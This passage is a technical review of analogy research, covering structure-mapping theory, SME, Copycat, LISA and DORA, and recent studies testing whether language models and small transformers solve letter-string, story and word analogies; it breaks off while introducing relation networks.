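| Comparison | Shared features | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | Many | Many | Another star system is like ours |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like the solar system |
| Relational category | Few | Many | The atom is a central force system |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun |

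Counting what two things have in common measures their overall similarity, not how good an analogy between them is. Gentner gives the example "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4." The number 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, but "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is just as good an analogy.

Sharing a category is closer to analogy when the category is defined by relations. In a central force system, for example, a central object attracts others that revolve around it. The category specifies roles instead of particular objects, so a mapping from it has no attributes to discard, such as the sun's yellow color. Gentner treats the difference from analogy as one of degree, since the objects in the base can be more or less like variables. Other categories, such as "dog", rely much more on shared features.

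To test the theory, Gentner asked people to write interpretations of comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb." Judges sorted the statements into features and relations. The interpretations contained more relations than features, but the same people's descriptions of objects did not. People rated an analogy as more apt when they had written more relational statements about it.

### The Structure-Mapping Engine

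Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program, SME. It receives each situation as a list of expressions. These are the main ones for the solar system and the atom:

| Solar system | Atom |
|---|---|
| GREATER(mass of sun, mass of planet) | GREATER(mass of nucleus, mass of electron) |
| ATTRACTS(sun, planet) | ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron) |
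| REVOLVES(planet, sun) | REVOLVES(electron, nucleus) |
| CAUSE(GRAVITY(mass of sun, mass of planet), ATTRACTS) | CAUSE(OPPOSITE-SIGN(charge of nucleus, charge of electron), ATTRACTS) |
| CAUSE(GREATER mass AND ATTRACTS, REVOLVES) | |
| GREATER(temperature of sun, temperature of planet) | |

SME starts with local matches. It pairs expressions that use the same relation or quantity, and then pairs their arguments by position. Relations must be identical, but quantities need not be if a matching relation links them, so temperature can correspond to mass. This gives 16 matches:

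- the two mass comparisons, with the sun's mass matching the nucleus's and the planet's matching the electron's (3)
- the temperature comparison with the atom's mass comparison, and the two temperatures with the two masses (3)
- ATTRACTS with ATTRACTS and REVOLVES with REVOLVES (2)
- each CAUSE in the solar system with the one in the atom (2)
- the sun's mass with the electron's, and the planet's with the nucleus's (2)
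- the sun and the planet, each with both the nucleus and the electron (4)

Many of these contradict each other, so SME next merges them into consistent mappings. Two relations can match only if their arguments do, which removes both CAUSE matches. For example, GRAVITY has no counterpart in the atom's list. The sun also cannot correspond to both the nucleus and the electron. SME builds the largest combinations that contain no conflict, and here there are three:

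| Things paired | Quantities paired | Relations included | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun–nucleus, planet–electron | Mass with mass | GREATER, ATTRACTS, REVOLVES | 6.03 |
| Sun–nucleus, planet–electron | Temperature with mass | GREATER | 4.04 |
| Sun–electron, planet–nucleus | Mass with mass | None | 1.87 |

The score of a mapping is the sum of the evidence for its matches. Two pieces of evidence for the same match, $e_1$ and $e_2$, combine as $1-(1-e_1)(1-e_2)$. In the last mapping, the match between the sun's mass and the electron's gets 0.2 because both are masses and 0.4 because their arguments can be paired:

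$$1-(1-0.2)(1-0.4)=0.52$$

Each match also passes 80% of its evidence down to the matches between its arguments, so the pair sun–electron gets $0.8\times0.52=0.416$. The pair planet–nucleus gets the same, and the total is $2\times0.52+2\times0.416=1.87$.

In the best mapping, the sun–nucleus pair receives evidence from every matched relation that involves it, giving it a score of about 0.98. The matches for attraction and revolution account for about 1.6 points of this mapping's lead over the temperature mapping. SME groups them with the mass comparison because it first merges matches that belong to the same structure in the base, and one CAUSE expression in the solar system connects all three. The temperature comparison is not connected to them. This merging step is how SME implements Gentner's preference for connected systems.

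Finally, SME looks for expressions in the base that are connected to the mapping but have no counterpart in the target. It rewrites them with the target's things in place of the base's:

$$\text{CAUSE}\big(\text{GREATER mass}\ \text{AND}\ \text{ATTRACTS},\ \text{REVOLVES}(\text{electron},\text{nucleus})\big)$$

The new inference is that the difference in mass and the attraction together cause the electron to revolve around the nucleus. By the same procedure, SME should also infer that gravity makes the nucleus attract the electron, which is wrong because the attraction is electrical. SME does not check whether an inference is true, and Falkenhainer and colleagues leave that to other programs.

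They also compared SME with people. In one story, a hunter misses a hawk because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of hers, and he promises never to attack hawks. In an analogous story, a country is attacked with missiles that miss, and it sells the attacker computers. In a look-alike story, which is similar only on the surface, an eagle gives a sportsman feathers and is killed by an arrow that carries them. People judged analogous stories to be sounder matches than look-alikes, but look-alikes were more likely to remind them of the original. SME scored the analogous story higher (22.4 against 16.8) when it used its rules for analogy, and the look-alike higher (7.7 against 6.4) when it used rules that count mainly features and simple relations.

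The rankings agreed with people's on all five sets of stories, but five is a small number, and the researchers had translated the stories into relations themselves. SME also did not have to find the original story in memory, so the test shows only that surface similarity is a plausible reason why one story reminds people of another.

### Copycat

Copycat, a program that Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed in the 1980s, solves letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" The usual answer is ijl, which replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. But ijd also fits if the rule is "replace the last letter with d", and ijk fits if the rule is "replace c with d". The answer therefore depends on how one describes the change from abc to abd.

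Copycat receives the letters in order and has to work out the relevant groups and relations itself. It does this with many small routines, which run in a partly random order. One may detect that b follows a in the alphabet, and another may group i, j and k as a run of successive letters. Others propose that c corresponds to k, since both come last, or that the rule is "replace the last letter with its successor". Applied to ijk, this rule gives ijl.

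*Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998) explains how the program Copycat settles on an answer. A number called the temperature starts high, which makes Copycat's choices more random, and falls as its description becomes more coherent. If Copycat gets stuck, the temperature can rise again, and the program then removes parts of its description and builds new ones.

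Copycat's description of one string can depend on the other strings. The letters in kji run backwards, so Copycat can replace "successor" with "predecessor" and answer kjh. In aabbcc, it can treat each pair of letters as a unit and answer aabbdd. A built-in network of concepts, the Slipnet, determines which concepts can replace each other and how easily. Researchers have since given such puzzles to language models.

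### LISA and DORA

SME and Copycat work directly on symbols. LISA, by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak, and DORA, by Leonidas Doumas, Hummel and Catherine Sandhofer, perform analogy using units that resemble those of a neural network. Both bind roles to fillers through the timing of the units' firing, whereas tensor products multiply the role vector by the filler vector.

To represent "John loves Mary", LISA activates the units for "John" and "lover" at the same moment, then those for "Mary" and "loved", and keeps alternating. To represent "Mary loves John", it uses the same units but activates "Mary" with "lover" and "John" with "loved". Only a few pairs can alternate before they start to overlap, so LISA can maintain only a few bindings at once. Hummel and Holyoak count this in the model's favour because people's working memory is limited too.

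In LISA, the things and roles in both situations connect to the same feature units. Suppose the second situation is "Ann admires Bob". When "John" and "lover" are active, they activate features such as being a person who feels strongly about someone. These features fit "admirer" better than "admired", which favours matching John to Ann, although John and Bob are both male, which favours matching him to Bob. LISA strengthens connections between units in the two situations that are active together, and the mapping emerges from these connections.

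LISA needs someone to supply the roles, whereas DORA learns them from objects that it first represents as unstructured collections of features. When DORA compares an elephant with a lorry, for example, the features they share, such as being large, receive activation from both, and a new unit learns to respond to those features. That unit can then act as a role, "large", and bind to new objects. If the elephant and the lorry are both grey, the role also includes greyness until comparisons with other large objects remove it.

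DORA can build relations from such roles. When it compares an elephant and a mouse with a lorry and a bicycle, the role "larger" is active with one thing and "smaller" with the other in both pairs. DORA learns a further unit that links the two roles, forming the relation "larger than". In DORA, a role fires just before its filler instead of at the same time. DORA still starts with input that is already divided into objects and useful features.

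### Do the inputs contain the answer?

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, objected that SME's inputs already contain the analogy. The two lists describe the sun and the nucleus with the same relations, and almost everything in the solar system's list is relevant to the comparison, so it is easy to find what the lists have in common. The harder step is deciding which of the many facts about the sun matter and how to describe them, and people did that before SME ran. Chalmers and colleagues also argued that this step cannot be separated from mapping, even in principle, and presented Copycat as a model that does both together.

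The choice of words decides the outcome. The atom's list contains OPPOSITE-SIGN where the solar system's contains GRAVITY, so the two explanations of attraction cannot match and mass corresponds to mass. If both lists had used one relation, such as "determines the force", the solar system's mass could have corresponded to the atom's charge. *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine* (Turney, 2008) gives mass and charge as the intended pair in its version of the analogy.

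Forbus and colleagues replied that SME's inputs usually contain irrelevant and misleading facts, such as the temperatures, and that other programs wrote some of the inputs. PHINEAS, for example, had no theory of heat and used SME to explain why a hot brick cools in cold water. It found a stored case in which water flows until two pressures are equal, matched temperature to pressure, and inferred a new process like the flow of water. It then worked out what corresponded to the pipe with the help of background knowledge about immersion and contact. PHINEAS built the new description by alternating between mapping and other kinds of reasoning.

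People see three prongs on an ambiguous figure when they compare it with a three-pronged figure, and four when they compare it with a four-pronged one. Mapping can thus affect how people describe what they see, but this does not make mapping and description inseparable. Physiologists learn a lot by studying the heart and lungs separately, even though the two organs depend on each other.

Forbus and colleagues also raised the same objection to Copycat. Its designers chose by hand which concepts can stand in for each other, and how easily, so it cannot make a correspondence they did not foresee. It receives letters as symbols, not as images, and it does not learn from the puzzles it solves.

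The reply is convincing on separability, since PHINEAS combined a separate mapping program with others and still formed new descriptions. It is less convincing on hand-coding. Forbus had designed the theory behind one of PHINEAS's main components, so people had already worked out the shared vocabulary used to describe heat and water. Turney also finds a lot of hand-coding in later attempts to automate the input. One program that turned sketches into relations relied on a database with more than 58,000 hand-coded concepts, and users had to label the parts of their sketches.

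Turney's own program takes only two lists of words as input, such as "sun, planet, gravity" and "nucleus, electron, electromagnetism". It estimates how two words are related from the phrases in which they occur together in a large body of text, then tries every way of pairing the lists, which is 5,040 ways for lists of seven words. On 20 problems it put 91.5% of the words in the intended pairs, while people averaged 87.6%. The best alternative method he tried reached 76.8%, so the relations in the text evidently helped. People still chose the words in the lists, and that choice already settles much of what is relevant to the analogy.

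The program in *FAME* (Jacob, Shani and Shahaf, 2023) took relations from several sources, including the language model GPT-3. It mapped 77.8% of the larger problems perfectly, where guessing would average 13.1%. On a set of analogies between two pairs of words with distant meanings, it got 77.5% right with GPT-3 and 50%, which is chance level, without it. The symbolic part of the program could find the mapping, but on these problems it depended on a neural network to supply the relations.

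According to Gentner and Forbus, other systems, including vision and language programs, have supplied most of SME's inputs for the past two decades. Some of these systems use neural networks.

### What each model starts with and what it guarantees

| Model | What people supply | What the model guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| SME, 1989 version | Relations in both situations, or a program that produces them | All mappings that are consistent and one-to-one |
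| Copycat | An alphabet, concepts and the links between them | No particular answer, since chance affects each run |
| LISA | Roles, fillers and their features | Explicit binding, but only of a few pairs at a time |
| DORA | Separate objects with useful features | Roles, once learned, that can bind to new things |

SME can need a lot of computation to guarantee the best mapping. If each situation consists of ten unconnected facts that all use the same feature, there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, possible mappings. Connected relations rule out most combinations, so SME usually runs quickly on well-organised descriptions. The current version is faster because it merges the highest-scoring groups of matches first. Its mappings are still consistent, but it may miss the best one.

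The guarantee also covers only the form of the mapping. The 1989 program would pair "revolves around" in one list with "revolves around" in the other, but not with "orbits" unless the two had already been identified as synonyms. Gentner and Forbus now allow relations with similar meanings to match through a more abstract relation. For example, "Fido raced around after Fluffy" and "Mary repeatedly texted Fred" can both be treated as cases of pursuing.

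LISA and DORA also search for a mapping differently from SME. They first select a structure in one situation and then project it onto the other, whereas SME compares both from the start. Gentner and Forbus cite an experiment in favour of SME's order. People who had half a second to respond found "Some bulldozers are salesmen" as comprehensible as "Some salesmen are bulldozers", although they rejected scrambled sentences. With 1.6 seconds, they strongly preferred "Some salesmen are bulldozers". These results fit a comparison that starts without a direction, but they do not show that people match symbols the way SME does.

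## Analogy in language models

Language models are trained mostly to predict the next token of ordinary text. They were not designed to draw analogies, and they have no matching procedure like SME's or hand-made network of concepts like Copycat's. Yet in 2022 Keith Holyoak, who had helped design LISA, and two other psychologists reported that one such model solved analogies about as well as university students. The dispute that followed was largely about Copycat's letter puzzles.

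### GPT-3 against students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on four kinds of analogy without training it on any of the tests. They compared it mainly with groups of 40 to 57 students.

| Test | What the solver has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | Complete a grid of digits that follows a rule | GPT-3 ahead |
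| Letter strings | Change a string in the same way as an example | GPT-3 ahead |
| Verbal analogies | Choose the fourth word | GPT-3 level or ahead on three sets of problems, slightly behind on one |
| Stories | Choose the story with the same causal structure | Students clearly ahead |

GPT-3's odds of solving the letter-string puzzles correctly were about 1.8 times the students', mainly because it did better on the easiest ones. Puzzles that were hard for the students tended to be hard for GPT-3 too, with a correlation of 0.70 across 41 kinds of puzzle. GPT-3's accuracy was lower on puzzles written as full sentences, but it stayed within the students' range.

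Webb and colleagues concluded that a general ability to find and extend relational patterns had emerged in GPT-3 from training on text. They could be confident that the model had never seen the digit matrices, which they had invented for the study, but they couldn't be sure of this for the letter strings.

### A shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, pointed out that web pages discuss letter puzzles, as Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during peer review, so GPT-3 might have been repeating patterns from its training text. Hodel and West made such copying less useful by putting the alphabet in a random order. Researchers call this type of test a counterfactual task. As *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) explains, the reasoning procedure stays the same while a familiar assumption changes, so a model with a general procedure should do about as well as before.

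The shuffled alphabet, split into groups of five to make counting easier, was

xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e

In one problem, "q a h v" changes to "q a h m", and the solver has to change "k w b f" in the same way. The letters q, a, h and v are in positions 13 to 16, and m is in position 18, so the first three letters stay the same and the last one moves forward two places. In the second string, f is in position 7 and t is two places after it, so the answer is "k w b t".

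Several wrong answers are tempting. The string "k w b m" copies the new letter but not its relation to the old one, "k w b z" shifts the last letter one place instead of two, and "k w b h" shifts it two places in the ordinary alphabet.

Hodel and West gave such problems to GPT-3 and 121 students. The students' accuracy stayed high, but GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change, including this one. Its accuracy stayed about the same on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, neither of which requires finding a new letter in the alphabet.

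Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more gradually, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the alphabet with a list of symbols. They tested more than 250 people and three OpenAI models. Across all versions of the simplest puzzles, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse, especially with symbols.

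The contrast was much weaker on harder puzzles, where the second string also has a different form, such as doubled letters. With one such difference, people got 35.8% right and GPT-4 got 27.1%. With three, both people and models did badly in every alphabet.

### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to Hodel and West, and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that the shuffled alphabet tests precise counting as well as analogy. A model has to work out the position of each letter to solve the example, and language models are known to count badly.

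The researchers tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Without being told to, GPT-4 usually wrote a short program to look up the positions of the letters. It then stated the rule in words and applied it. It solved 40 of 60 problems with a step of one place and 30 of 60 with a step of two, about as many as people did. GPT-4 without programs did significantly worse. The results were nearly the same with a second shuffled alphabet that the researchers created for the reply.

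Of GPT-4's 50 mistakes, 23 followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Suppose "x k l y w" changes to "x y l k w" and the solver has to change "h r q a j" in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters, which gives "j r q a h". But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives "h a q r j". A similar share of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data were of this kind.

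The best evidence for the reply comes from ten problems in which GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by two places. Its success on these problems depended on whether it used a program to measure the step in the example. It did so in one problem and answered correctly. In the other nine it assumed that the step was one place and answered incorrectly.

Counting is not the whole explanation, though. Lewis and Mitchell asked the models directly for the letter before or after a given letter in each made-up alphabet, and the models were mostly right. They also changed the digit matrices by moving the gap, which had always been in the last cell, to a random cell. People's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%, while GPT-4's fell from 81.0% to 47.7%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions, so it had understood the format. The original version may have suited language models because filling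 a gap at the end means continuing a text, which is what they are trained to do.

Researchers also disagree about what a comparison with people can show. Webb and colleagues think a test of analogy should separate it from other skills, such as counting. Hodel and West tested people only to check that their puzzles were still solvable. They note that adults would beat children on these tests, but nobody would conclude from this that children cannot reason about new problems.

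### Greek letters and symbols

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) compared 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four language models on five short letter puzzles. In one puzzle, "d e" changes to "d f f", so "g h" should change to "g i i". All of them then attempted the same five kinds of puzzle in the Greek alphabet, which was new to the children, and in an invented "alphabet" of keyboard symbols. The relevant alphabet or symbol list was shown with every puzzle. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

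| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude-3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children did no worse with symbols than with letters they knew. Every model did worse with Greek letters and worse still with symbols, where all four scored below the children.

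Stevenson and colleagues looked for the cause of the models' errors by testing each part of the task alone. The models could repeat a character in any alphabet, which does not depend on the order of the list. With symbols, they had trouble applying the rules "two places on" and "one place back". Yet when asked directly, Claude-3.5 could name the neighbours of a symbol about as well as those of a letter, so it had the knowledge but failed to use it in the puzzle. The models also sometimes copied a change literally, for example answering "g c c" where the example had changed "a b" to "a c c". Such answers made up between 5% and 21% of the models' responses, while children and adults never gave them.

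The models had to answer within ten tokens, so they could not work through the steps in writing, while the children could take their time. This matters because step-by-step reasoning often determined the outcome of the picture-matching tests. Stevenson and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024.

### Models that reason before they answer

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) repeated the shuffled-alphabet test in November 2026 with five newer models, using 600 problems for each step size. They ran GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting and the others at their default settings.

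| Model | Step of one place (%) | Step of two places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People had scored 51.5% on the two-place problems in the study by Webb and colleagues. Four of the five models beat that figure, and GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes. Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.4, but even at its low reasoning setting it got 89.3% of the one-place problems right, far ahead of the models of 2024.

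Long and colleagues used a single alphabet, and the problems have been public since 2023, so some may have been in the models' training text. Testing the models on a new alphabet would show whether they had memorised answers. Memorisation cannot be the general explanation, however, because the other models still failed at particular kinds of change. On problems that required replacing an out-of-place letter in a sequence with steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% right and GLM-5.3 got 7%. Some of these failures may not be failures of analogy, because Long and colleagues accepted only one answer per problem. In the 2024 study, all ten of GPT-4's wrong answers on this kind of problem followed another valid rule.

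Newer results show that some language models can apply a letter rule to an unfamiliar alphabet, contrary to the earlier claim that they cannot. These results do not settle whether GPT-3 and GPT-4 had the underlying analogical ability. Those models may have had it but lacked a way to look up letters, which step-by-step reasoning would provide, or they may have lacked the ability itself, which later training could have added.

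### Analogies between stories

Letter puzzles have few relations, and the solver can see all of them. Story analogies are closer to those that Gentner's theory describes, because the solver has to notice that one event causes another and that the same causal relation holds in another story.

Webb and colleagues used 18 sets of stories that Gentner and others had written for experiments with people. In one set, a mule sees some pears on a window sill and thinks they are rotten. He wants to get some to check, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. In the analogous story, a girl suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but she can't afford them and is disappointed. In the rival story, the girl simply wants the records. She can't afford them and only afterwards decides that they are probably boring. The rival story has nearly the same events but different causes.

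When the source story had different characters and objects from the two candidate stories, GPT-3's choices were not clearly better than chance. The students did much better, and 15 of the 54 chose correctly on every story. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3, but when Lewis and Mitchell reanalyzed the data, they found that it was right on 16 of the 18 problems when the correct story came first and on only 11 when it came second. In their own experiment, order again affected GPT-4's choices but not people's.

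Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that a shortcut might be possible, because the analogous story often follows the source sentence by sentence, as the one about the records does, while the incorrect story does not. They rewrote the correct stories to remove this resemblance. The rewriting seemed to affect the models more than it affected people, though Lewis and Mitchell state this result cautiously.

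Early models also did badly on a larger collection, StoryAnalogy. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), ChatGPT picked the best analogy out of four stories 44.2% of the time and GPT-3 did so 35.8% of the time. Guessing gives 25%, and people got 85.7%. Showing the models worked examples first lowered both models' scores.

People also use analogies to solve problems. In a classic experiment, participants had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, when a ray strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Few people think of this unaided, but more do after reading about a general who splits up his army and sends small groups along different roads to a fortress.

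GPT-3 behaved similarly. Given only the tumour problem, it suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. After the story of the general, it suggested converging rays and could match the general to the doctor and the army to the rays. When two irrelevant stories accompanied the general's, it suggested the injection again until the researchers prompted it to consider the earlier stories, a hint that people often need too. The problem is famous, so the solution was probably in GPT-3's training data, but GPT-3 did not produce that solution without the analogy.

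Another problem, taken from research with children, was to move gumballs into a bowl out of reach, using objects such as a cardboard tube. GPT-3 could match the elements of this problem to those of a story about a genie moving jewels, but most of its solutions made no mechanical sense. Webb and colleagues attribute this to its poor grasp of physics, which is plausible, but the result also shows that matching the elements of two situations is not enough to solve a problem by analogy. In all these tests, the helpful story was in the prompt, and GPT-3 had no memory of past episodes to search for one.

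### Finding a relation and applying it

A model can fail an analogy because it misses the relation or because it finds the relation but does not apply it. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these failures inside three open models, Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, using prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell.

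The researchers excluded analogies that relied on facts that a model lacked, so that missing knowledge could not explain a wrong answer. They also excluded any that the model could complete without the first pair, because it might have solved those by association alone, for example by linking "1984" to Orwell. For each model, they then studied 500 analogies that it got right and 500 that it got wrong.

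First, they blocked the last token from attending to some of the earlier words. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers mattered, but blocking "Persuasion" made little difference. The vector at "Jane Austen" evidently carries what the model needs from the first pair. To find out what that vector contained, they copied it into another prompt that led the model to describe it in words, for instance by giving "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" as a pattern. The vector contained facts about the author and the book whether or not the model answered the analogy correctly, but it contained the relation "author of" much more often when the answer was correct.

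Next they took analogies the model had got wrong and replaced the first pair with one that had the same relation but came from an analogy the model had got right. This corrected 32% to 38% of the answers, depending on the model. Information in these models moves only from earlier words to later ones, so the vectors at "Persuasion is to Jane Austen" are the same whatever comes next. If a first pair has led to the right answer once, its vectors therefore carry the relation just as well before a new word, and the remaining failures must arise later. The new word may be harder than the old one, so this does not prove that the models have a general problem with applying relations.

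In those remaining cases, Lee and colleagues copied the vector at "Jane Austen" to "as", the word linking the two pairs. This corrected another 26% to 38%, which suggests that the relation was available but did not reach the place where the model had to use it. The figures are somewhat too high because they are for whichever combination of layers worked best, and the two experiments covered only three relations (author, composer and official language). Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mostly find it hard to discover the relation but easy to apply it.

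### Aligning two stories

Lee and colleagues also tested models on stories, using a version of StoryAnalogy with two options. One option was analogous to the source story, and the other shared many of its nouns but not its meaning. A model got credit only if it chose correctly with the options in both orders, which controls for bias towards the first option.

To measure how well two stories line up inside the model, they compared the vector of every token in one story with that of every token in the other. Two tokens are a mutual best match if each is the other's most similar token. The alignment score is the number of such matches divided by the number of tokens in the shorter story. Here is an example with invented similarities and two words from each story:

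| | air | lungs |
|---|---|---|
| water | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| house | 0.2 | 0.5 |

"Water" and "air" are each other's best match, as are "house" and "lungs", so the score is 2/2 = 1. If the similarity of "house" and "air" were 0.55, the best match for "house" would be "air", but the best match for "air" would still be "water", leaving one mutual match and a score of 0.5. Like Gentner's theory, the measure pairs each thing with only one other thing.

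When a model chose correctly, the source aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor, especially in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the source aligned better with the distractor in most layers. Shared nouns would favour the distractor, so they cannot explain the better alignment with the analogous story. But the measure counts all tokens, including words like "the", so similar sentence structure could also raise it. Lee and colleagues did not change the alignment to see whether the choice changed, so the alignment may be a by-product of whatever makes the model choose well.

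They also trained probes to distinguish analogous pairs of stories from pairs with shared nouns. Accuracy averaged 82.9% in layers 20 to 30. This is weaker evidence, because a probe could distinguish the pairs by detecting the shared nouns.

### Learning a mapping between two domains

Researchers don't know which analogies a pretrained model saw during training. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts.

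The facts concern two groups of ten things. Every ordered pair in the first group has a randomly labelled relation, such as "A r1 B" or "B r2 C". The second group has the same relations between its own members, so if P, Q and R are the counterparts of A, B and C, then "P r1 Q" and "Q r2 R" are also facts. A special token, f, links each thing to its counterpart. The training text includes "A f P" and "B f Q", and in the test the network has to complete "C f" with R. The training text never connects C and R directly, so they are related only by having the same place in the two structures.

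The networks first memorised the training facts, then learned to combine two facts into new ones, and finally learned to find counterparts they had not seen.

Minegishi and colleagues explain the last stage in two parts. Training first arranges the embeddings so that the two groups have the same shape. In an invented two-dimensional example, A, B and C could be at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and P, Q and R at (5, 1), (6, 1) and (5, 3). Every counterpart is then the same step away, and the second part is to take that step:

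$$e_R \approx e_C + f = (0,2) + (5,1) = (5,3)$$

In the transformer, f attends to C, copies C's vector and adds it to f's own vector. The vectors then form a parallelogram, like the one for "king" and "queen", except that the network learned it from matching relations instead of from neighbouring words.

Three measurements fit this account. Before the network began to succeed, the distances between counterparts shrank and attention from f to the first thing rose. As accuracy rose, the step between counterparts came to point in the direction of f's embedding. Minegishi and colleagues accept that this evidence is mostly correlational. The basic result also rests on few cases, because holding out 10% of ten counterpart facts leaves only one test fact per run, although the pattern recurs with larger groups.

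The mapping fails to appear under many conditions, even when the network learns to combine facts:

| Setting | Mapping appears | Mapping does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Number of relation labels | 10,000 | 100 |
| Counterpart facts held out of training | 10% | 90% |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 0 to 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Length of the vectors | 128 or 256 | 64, almost always |

The effect of the labels makes sense because relations that repeat within a group make it harder to tell which things correspond. Each group has 90 ordered pairs, so with 10,000 labels almost every relation in a group occurs only once and identifies a specific pair. With 100 labels, many would occur more than once. Real analogies are more like the case with 100 labels, since relations such as "attracts" hold between many different things.

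Bigger networks did not reliably do better. Vectors of length 512 made the mapping harder to learn, and networks with more layers needed a different learning rate. In some runs with 1,000 labels, the network learned the mapping and later lost it. Accuracy also fell steadily as the researchers made the two structures less alike, which is a limitation because most real analogies are imperfect.

To test whether larger models behave similarly, Minegishi and colleagues gave two Gemma 2 models a prompt describing two small groups with matching relations. In the later layers, the vectors for corresponding members of the two groups moved closer together as the right answer became more probable. Llama models showed similar patterns. This is more a parallel with the small networks than confirmation of the same mechanism, because a model that matched the members in some other way might show the same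 pattern.

### What training has to contain, and in what order

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) proved in *Feature Resemblance* the conditions under which a very simple transformer will carry a property from one thing to another. Suppose the training facts are that a chair is for resting, a sofa is for resting, and a sofa is furniture. The test is whether the network concludes that a chair is furniture.

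At the start, the words' embeddings are all at right angles to one another, so nothing links "chair" with "sofa". Because the network has to link both words to "resting", training makes the first layer turn them into almost the same vector. Whatever the next layer then learns about sofas also applies to chairs. Xu and colleagues proved that the network answers every test question correctly if it trains on all the facts together and sees the ones about shared properties often enough. It also succeeds if it learns the shared properties first and "a sofa is furniture" afterwards.

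Training in the reverse order fails. If the network first learns that a chair is for resting and that a sofa is furniture, and only later that a sofa is for resting, it fits all three facts but does no better than chance on the test. When the first phase ends, the vectors for "chair" and "sofa" are still at right angles. In the proof, the first layer is then frozen, which contributes to the failure. But when Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on similar data without freezing anything, it failed too. They also fine-tuned larger pretrained models on facts in ordinary English.

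| Success on the test (%) | All facts together | Shared properties first | A shared property last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, invented facts | 100 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3 1B | 73 | 86 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 85 | 72 | 33 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84 | 75 | 34 |

The order mattered in every model, though less in the pretrained ones, which had already learned something about chairs and sofas. The theorems cover only a single simplified attention layer with long vectors, small starting weights and a small learning rate.

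In this report's terms, being for resting is a feature, so the inference from sofas to chairs relies on shared features. Gentner would call that similarity, not analogy. Xu and colleagues reply that their definition also covers analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D" if each pair is treated as a single item, but their experiments do not test such pairs. Minegishi and colleagues' networks come closer to Gentner's definition, because the items they match share only their positions in a structure.

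The proofs also apply to chains of facts. If the Louvre is in Paris and Paris is in France, the network should conclude that the Louvre is in France. Xu and colleagues show that this problem has the same form as the chair problem, with Paris in place of the sofa, provided that the network also sees the trivial fact that Paris is Paris. Without it, the network doesn't connect Paris as an answer with Paris as the subject of a question, and never aligns the Louvre with Paris. GPT-2 got 99.7% of such chains right when its training included these identity facts, and none when it did not.

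## Networks with relations built in, and the matrix puzzles that test them

The networks described so far had to learn from their training data that relations matter. Researchers can also design a network so that it has to compare things. Building in this requirement is called a relational inductive bias. Every network has some built-in assumptions. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so what it learns about a shape in one corner also holds in the others. Designs for relational reasoning similarly assume that the same way of comparing things should work for any pair.

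### Scoring every pair

A relation network compares the objects in a scene two at a time. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, define it as

$$\mathrm{RN}(O)=f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i,o_j)\Big)$$

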